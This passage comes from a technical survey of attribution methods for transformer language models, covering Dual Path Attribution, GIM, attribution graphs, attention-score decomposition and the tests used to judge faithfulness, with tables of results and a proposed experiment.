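| At random | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Feed-forward units, by activation size | 27.2 | 26.7 |
| Attention heads, by activation size | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Attribution patching (a gradient estimate) | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Dual Path Attribution | 123.5 | 86.9 |

The score of 123.5 exceeds 100 because restoring only helpful components made the model more confident than it originally was. On the second task, ranking heads by the size of their activations did better than Dual Path Attribution. Jantsch and colleagues note that their method found a small effective set much sooner, and that its score fell when components that oppose the answer were restored.

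The paper also compares Dual Path Attribution with activation patching, which overwrites one component at a time and reruns the model. The two sets of scores for 1,024 attention heads had a correlation of 0.80 and agreed on 14 of the top 20 heads. This check covered only heads, so it is not evidence that the feed-forward scores are right. Dual Path Attribution was also much faster, taking 129 seconds on long question-answering prompts, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

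The best balance between the two paths depended on what was being scored. Token scores were most accurate with 50 to 70 percent of the weight on content, and component scores with about 20 percent. Jantsch and colleagues chose 50 percent as a compromise.

### GIM: when one token covers for another

Gradients can also miss components that influence attention weights. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to attention self-repair. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If the first token's query-key score drops sharply, the softmax shifts its weight to the second token and the output is still 1.

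If $G_j$ is the gradient for attention weight $\alpha_j$, the gradient for the corresponding query-key score is

$$\alpha_j\Big(G_j - \sum_k \alpha_k G_k\Big).$$

With $G = (1, 1, 0)$, this is $0.5 \times (1 - 1) = 0$ for the first token's score, and it is also 0 for the second token's score. Everything that helped produce those two scores through the queries and keys therefore gets no credit from this head.

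GIM leaves the prediction unchanged but computes the gradient as if the softmax were less sharp, by dividing the query-key scores by a temperature of 2 during the backward pass. Scores of 4, 4 and 0 normally give weights of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. At a temperature of 2, they give 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the formula above gives 0.030 for the first token instead of 0.0045. The adjustment works only because the third token has a different value. If the first two tokens were the only ones, the result would be zero at any temperature.

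GIM's other two changes were already used in LRP. It holds the normalization divisor constant and halves the gradient wherever two computed quantities are multiplied, including inside a gated feed-forward unit.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven language models and six datasets. These are the results for three models on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against evidence. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and then sufficiency, where lower is better:

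| Method | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.46 / 0.71 | 0.43 / 0.59 |
| LRP, constant attention | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.75 | 0.30 / 0.63 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.23 |
| GIM | 0.62 / 0.26 | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.31 |

GIM is slightly better than AttnLRP on the two Llama models and worse on the small Qwen model, where the temperature adjustment sometimes made scores less faithful. Edin and colleagues could not explain this. In tests on the model's internal vectors, GIM did best in early layers, but Integrated Gradients did slightly better than GIM in the middle and late layers.

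GIM's added credit suits the question of what contributed to an output. Edin and colleagues compare the two tokens to two soldiers in a firing squad. Each shot was fatal, so both soldiers are responsible, even though the prisoner would still have died if one had missed. *WISH* instead gives a token no credit if another would have replaced it, which suits the question of what the model needed to produce the output.

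### Attribution graphs: detailed feed-forward networks, fixed attention

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) focused mainly on feed-forward networks and studied them in detail, whereas gradient-weighted attention maps focus on attention. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace a model's feed-forward networks. It has up to 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at any position. Each feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

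For a given prompt, they draw a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next words. They hold attention weights and normalization divisors constant, so every connection between features is linear. A connection's strength is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features that promote those words' first letters, which together lead to "DAG".

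For an 18-layer test model, the replacement produced the same most likely next word as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore added error nodes, which make up the difference between the two models on each prompt but are themselves unexplained. They also tested the graph's connections by disabling features in the original model. The effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions.

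Holding attention constant leaves a larger gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but does not show that attention went to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the question, but not to option B being the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless".

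*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions whether a trained replacement is necessary, reporting that many transcoder features are essentially ordinary feed-forward neurons. It builds graphs directly from the original neurons. With 10 to 100 active units, these graphs accounted for more of the model's computation than one type of transcoder but less than another.

### Explaining where attention goes

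Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the missing explanation four months after the original paper. A query-key score is a product of two vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, W_Q W_K^{\top} f_b^{\top} ,$$

where $f_a$ is a feature at the attending position and $f_b$ a feature at the attended one. Kamath and colleagues list the largest pairs and record how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph.

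In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a feature that marks correct answers, but error nodes hid how the model had computed that feature.

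Kamath and colleagues explain attention better, but to keep track of individual heads, they replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. As a result, the connections through feed-forward networks are no longer linear. Their method also explains query-key scores one at a time, although each attention weight depends on the scores at other positions too.

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) accounts for that competition without needing a replacement model. It found that the components involved in the indirect object task in three language models changed with the structure of the prompt, so no single circuit explained the task. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a few interpretable directions in which queries and keys match.

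*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead, training it further so that each head attends to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90 percent of the attention behind a connection between features then took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The resulting graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original model may distribute the same work differently.

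## How attributions are tested, and where the tests disagree

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Choosing between methods therefore requires an outside check, and researchers mainly use these:

| Test | Standard of comparison | Main assumption |
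|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The output as more and more tokens disappear | The model treats a gap in the text as missing information |
| Known evidence | Tokens that people or programs have marked as decisive | The model relied on those tokens |
| Leave-one-out | The output after removing one token | A token's importance is its effect while all the others remain |

Each assumption can fail, and the choice of test can change which method comes out ahead.

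### Text unlike the training data

Perturbation tests remove or mask words, which can make a text unlike the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask token. Because that input never appeared in the training data, the output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings.

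The replacement still causes the change in confidence. But Hase and colleagues object that readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and here the score partly reflects chance details of training.

One study compared five ways of removing tokens by training BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, deleting 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random, and measuring accuracy. Using mask tokens and blocking attention lowered accuracy the least. Replacing embeddings with zeros (the method Huang and Chan used to test Grad-ELLM on larger models) lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than using mask tokens. Averaging over words suggested by a language model produces more natural text, but its accuracy was often more than 10 points below that of the best option. Accuracy only indirectly measures how unfamiliar the altered text is to the model, because a natural-sounding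 replacement can also lower accuracy by introducing false evidence.

Hase and colleagues' solution is to add a copy of every training example with most of its tokens removed. This lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the test results. These are sufficiency scores for BERT on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They measure the fall in confidence, in percentage points, when only the chosen tokens remain, so lower is better:

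| Method | Ordinary models | Models trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 |

LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs for many masked copies of the text. Anchors looks for a few words that almost always produce the same prediction. Anchors beat LIME on the ordinary models but lost to it on the others, so the ranking depended on how the models had learned to handle masked words.

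Random search tries random subsets of words, typically using up to 1,000 model runs, and keeps the subset with the best test score. Across five datasets and both kinds of model, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A negative sufficiency score means that the model was more confident with a few words than with the whole text. Such a subset scores well but may not explain how the model used the whole text.

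*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires scores to predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance. Those changes must also be valid for the model. For masking, the model must have seen masked text during training.

### Retraining after removal

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR (Hooker et al., 2019), deletes the inputs an attribution method ranks highest from the training data, trains a new model, and measures how far its accuracy falls. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts ROAR to text and compares the result with that of deleting random tokens.

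The new model has been trained on inputs with gaps, but it may learn to use evidence that the original did not use. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and the original model relied only on "superb". Once "superb" is removed, a new model can learn from "brilliant" and do just as well. The 2021 paper therefore recomputes the scores after each round of removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) says that Hooker and colleagues had foreseen the problem but did not observe it in practice.

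*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes another distortion. In images, pixels with negative scores stay in place, and where they overlap the object, they can reveal it to the retrained model. Retraining can still expose a misleading deletion result. *Double Trouble* (2021) used retraining to recheck a method that replaces words with a language model's suggestions, and found that the method did no better than deleting one word at a time.

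Deletion and insertion without retraining remain common because they take much less computation. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) removes tokens from vision-language models in up to 20 groups. For images, it changes the pixels and reruns the image encoder at every step, so the remaining image tokens no longer contain information from the removed patches. But it ranks tokens by the absolute value of their scores, so a token with a score of −3 is removed before one with a score of 2, although removing the first should raise the output. Pramanik and colleagues also rely mainly on perturbation measures to evaluate HETA. They report that retraining gave the same ranking of methods but omit the figures.

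### Looking for the verb's subject

Arras and colleagues avoided removing tokens by choosing a task with a known answer. A model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb in about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each sentence has one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, such as "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets". A grammar parser located the subject, which a good explanation of the difference between the two verb forms' logits should highlight.

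The six models came from the BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 families and chose the right verb in 92 to 97 percent of sentences. Arras and colleagues scored only the correct predictions, using four measures:

- The top-two score is the share of sentences in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belongs to the subject.
- Reciprocal rank is 1 if a subject token ranks first, ½ if the best one ranks second, ⅓ if it ranks third, and so on.
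- Relevance mass is the share of all positive scores that falls on the subject.
- Per-token accuracy counts a subject token as correct if its score is positive, and any other token as correct if its score is zero or negative.

These are the average reciprocal ranks, where higher is better:

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
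| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP, constant attention | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

Random scores do worse on BERT because it reads the whole sentence, with a median of 28 tokens, whereas GPT-2 and Llama see only the 8 or 9 tokens before the verb. Arras and colleagues did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, which normalizes after each addition. The best method on each measure was:

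| Model | Top two | Reciprocal rank | Relevance mass | Per-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | AttnLRP and Gradient, 0.775 | Gradient, 0.718 | AttnLRP, 0.260 | Gradient×Input, 0.497 |
| BERT-large | AttnLRP, 0.641 | AttnLRP, 0.580 | AttnLRP, 0.224 | Gradient×Input, 0.513 |
| GPT-2 small | ALTI-Logit, 0.867 | ALTI-Logit, 0.808 | LRP, 0.367 | Gradient×Input, 0.565 |
| GPT-2 XL | ALTI-Logit, 0.885 | ALTI-Logit, 0.852 | LRP, 0.407 | Gradient×Input, 0.608 |
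| Llama 3.2, 1B | AttnLRP, 0.884 | AttnLRP, 0.814 | AttnLRP, 0.387 | Gradient×Input, 0.512 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | AttnLRP, 0.885 | AttnLRP, 0.764 | AttnLRP, 0.364 | Gradient×Input, 0.514 |

Random scores reach a per-token accuracy of 0.50, and every method except Gradient×Input falls below that on every model. These low results are mostly due to the measure. In "these keys", the word "these" is also evidence for a plural verb, but the measure counts a positive score for it as a mistake. The Gradient method uses the length of the gradient, which is never negative, so nearly every token outside the subject counts as a mistake, and the method scores only 0.041 on BERT.

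Test results depend on the annotations as well as the measure. Ferrando and colleagues had tested ALTI-Logit on a similar benchmark that always marked the first subject in the sentence as the right one, even when the verb belonged to another. They reported a reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.81 after Arras and colleagues corrected the error. Even a correct annotation identifies only the word that should determine whether the verb is singular or plural. Two thirds of the correct verbs were plural, so a model biased toward plurals could sometimes be right without using the subject.

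### Why the winner changes between GPT-2 and Llama

Arras and colleagues cannot explain why ALTI-Logit performs best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, since the models have mostly similar components. ALTI-Logit's success is surprising because, unlike LRP and AttnLRP, it does not trace feed-forward contributions back to tokens.

The reversal seems to come mostly from AttnLRP's rules for products and softmax, rather than from the feed-forward networks. ALTI-Logit and LRP with constant attention both hold the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed, but only LRP passes relevance through the feed-forward networks. ALTI-Logit leads constant-attention LRP by about 0.10 on both GPT-2 models and by 0.09 on the smaller Llama, and trails it by 0.065 on the larger one. The effect of switching from constant attention to AttnLRP varies more across models. The switch lowers the score by 0.07 to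 0.10 on GPT-2 and raises it by 0.14 to 0.28 on Llama. The product rule applies to more operations in Llama, whose feed-forward networks are gated, but gates can't be the whole explanation, because AttnLRP also beats constant attention on BERT, which has none.

Another possible cause is the special token that opens a Llama input. In the five example heatmaps, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both this token and the subject. If the token often ranked first, it would push the subject to second place and halve the reciprocal rank. Repeating the calculation without the token would test this.

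ALTI-Logit's better results on GPT-2 also don't show that the feed-forward networks contributed little. Suppose the logit difference is 5, of which the subject supplies 1 directly through attention and the feed-forward networks supply 4. ALTI-Logit can give the subject a score of 1, rank it first, and be marked fully correct while leaving the other 4 unassigned to any token. Grammatical agreement suits such a method because the word that determines the correct form is usually at another position, so its information must travel through attention.

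### Removing one token at a time

In symbols, a token's leave-one-out score is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. For a linear model without constant terms, LRP gives exactly these scores. You and colleagues measured how far this agreement survives in BERT-base, using short film reviews (SST) and longer ones (IMDB). They removed each token by blocking attention to it, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated the changes with the attribution scores.

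They also ran an ordinary perturbation test, in which a larger gap between removing the least and the most important tokens first is better:

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
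| LRP, constant attention | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Holding attention constant gave attributions that agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP's did on the short SST reviews, and almost equally well on the long IMDB reviews. AttnLRP did better in the perturbation test on SST, while constant attention did better on IMDB.

Leave-one-out does worse than both LRP methods on the perturbation test. Redundant words can cause this. If either of two words is enough for a positive verdict, removing just one changes little, so leave-one-out ranks both near the bottom. A test that removes the highest-ranked words first then keeps these two until late, and the prediction barely falls before that. Attention self-repair can have the same effect.

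You et al. next replaced AttnLRP's rule with constant attention in selected layers. On SST, changing layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, while changing any one of the first four layers raised it to at most 0.23. Changing the last six layers together gave 0.55, compared with 0.29 for the first six and 0.52 for all twelve. The pattern was weaker on IMDB, where the correlation reached 0.30 with constant attention in the first seven to nine layers and fell to 0.20 when only the last two layers changed.

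AttnLRP tries to account for changes in attention, which constant attention ignores, yet its correlation is lower. This suggests that AttnLRP estimates those changes badly in the middle and later layers, which fits You and colleagues' criticism of its softmax rule. The perturbation gap is a less consistent guide. On SST, it was 0.98 with constant attention in layers 2 to 12 and fell to 0.79 when layer 1 was included.

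AttnLRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication, which also limits their agreement with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out gives each factor in $2 \times 3 \times 4$ a score of 24 in either order. (These scores add up to 72 rather than 24, so leave-one-out lacks completeness.) In You and colleagues' two equivalent image classifiers, AttnLRP had correlations with leave-one-out of 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 on both, so a method can treat equivalent networks alike and still fail to match the effects of removal.

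### Why one number per token may not be enough

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, question whether any single score per token can predict such effects. An additive model gives each token a fixed weight, which may depend on its position, and adds the weights up:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i).$$

They prove that a transformer without position information cannot compute such a function, unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token. Consider the inputs "perfect", "perfect perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect". Every position starts with the same vector and therefore has the same value vector $v$. The attention weights sum to one, so attention returns

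$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v = v$$

however many copies there are. The residual connection and the feed-forward network then receive the same vectors each time and produce the same result. Repeating the argument in every layer shows that the output never changes, whereas an additive model would add another weight for each copy.

The proof does not cover most models in use, because position information makes the copies different. A fixed start token also breaks the argument, because its share of the attention falls as the number of copies grows. Leemann and colleagues reply that the feed-forward network would have to undo the softmax for every possible input, which they consider unrealistic for networks of reasonable size.

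They also tested unmodified models by training BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on texts generated from ten words with known weights between −1.5 and 1.5, with labels drawn from an additive formula. Each added copy of "perfect", whose weight was 1.5, should have raised the output by 1.5, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant. Simple fully connected networks learned the pattern fairly well. Shapley values for BERT and GPT-2 overstated the weight of "perfect" in short inputs and understated it in long ones.

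A complete attribution for one input can still be correct. DecompX's scores can add up to the logit exactly because they divide up a calculation that has already happened. But a score of 2 does not mean that removing the token will lower the logit by 2 whatever else is removed, because the softmax redistributes attention among the remaining tokens.

Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

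$$F(t) = \sum_i \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}\, v(t_i).$$

Suppose "great" has a value of 4 and "the" has a value of 0, and $e^s$ is 3 for "great" and 1 for "the". The text "the great" scores $(3 \times 4 + 1 \times 0)/4 = 3$. Removing "great" lowers the score to 0, and removing "the" raises it to 4. Adding a second "the" to the original text lowers the score from 3 to 2.4.

In a test that removed up to ten random tokens, SLALOM's squared error in predicting the change in the model's output was up to 70 percent lower than that of the next-best method, LRP. This version of SLALOM had an advantage because it was fitted to the model's outputs for similarly shortened texts. In a standard test based only on the order of tokens, where lower scores are better, SLALOM and Shapley values both averaged 0.032, close to LRP's 0.041. A ranking test can therefore miss a large difference in how well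 the sizes of the scores predict the effect of removing tokens. SLALOM's formula has no term for feed-forward networks, but its fitted parameters can absorb some of their effect.

### Detecting a missing feed-forward contribution

A perturbation test can detect that an attribution method omits feed-forward networks only if the omission changes how the method ranks the tokens. Partly for this reason, we can learn little about feed-forward networks from the near tie between TransMM and Transformer Attribution on ImageNet. A test against known evidence can detect the omission if the decisive token affects the prediction through a feed-forward network at its own position, but in the grammar benchmark the subject usually affects the prediction from a distance. Leave-one-out is more sensitive because it compares the sizes of the tokens' effects as well as their order.

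The result also depends on how a token is removed. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) stops every position from attending to the removed token, so the other tokens keep their position numbers. In the earlier "Hong Kong" example, this would leave the vector for "Hong" in the residual stream at the last position, where the feed-forward unit could still add 4 to the logit of "Kong". The test would miss the same contribution that gradient-weighted attention leaves out, but replacing the embedding of "Hong" would reveal it.

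A test that masks tokens cannot show which component carried a token's effect on the output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* masks the top-ranked tokens in one experiment and the top-ranked components in another. Only the second experiment can directly show that an attribution method has overlooked a feed-forward network. Leaving the feed-forward network out of DecompX's calculation lowered its scores on masking tests, but this did not show how much of each token's effect had passed through the network.

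A more direct design would measure each token's effect twice. First, replace token $i$ and let the model run normally. Then replace it again while holding every feed-forward output at its value for the original text. If $f_{\text{frozen}}$ is the output of the second run, the difference is

$$G_i = \big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big) - \big(f(x) - f_{\text{frozen}}(x_{\setminus i})\big) = f_{\text{frozen}}(x_{\setminus i}) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

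Replacing "Hong" lowers the logit by 4 in the normal run and doesn't change it in the frozen run, so $G_i$ is 4. Replacing the earlier word, which adds 2 through attention alone, lowers the logit by 2 in both runs, so $G_i$ is 0.

The experimenter would then compute two attributions with identical rules for attention, normalization and the output head. One would trace feed-forward outputs back to tokens, and the other would leave them as separate terms, as ALTI-Logit does. If the tracing rule is right, the difference between a token's two scores should be close to $G_i$. To see where the omission matters, the experimenter would change one layer at a time, as You et al. did with attention, and freeze only that layer's feed-forward network.

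Training the model on masked text, as Hase and colleagues recommend, would make inputs with replaced tokens less unfamiliar to it. Freezing also creates unfamiliar combinations, so the first trial should use a small model with hand-set weights and known contributions. Arras and colleagues suggest such models, along with synthetic tasks, for future tests. The trial should also replace tokens in pairs, because replacing them one at a time can count the same contribution twice. For example, if a feed-forward unit adds 0.2 only when two tokens are both present, replacing either one removes the whole 0.2.
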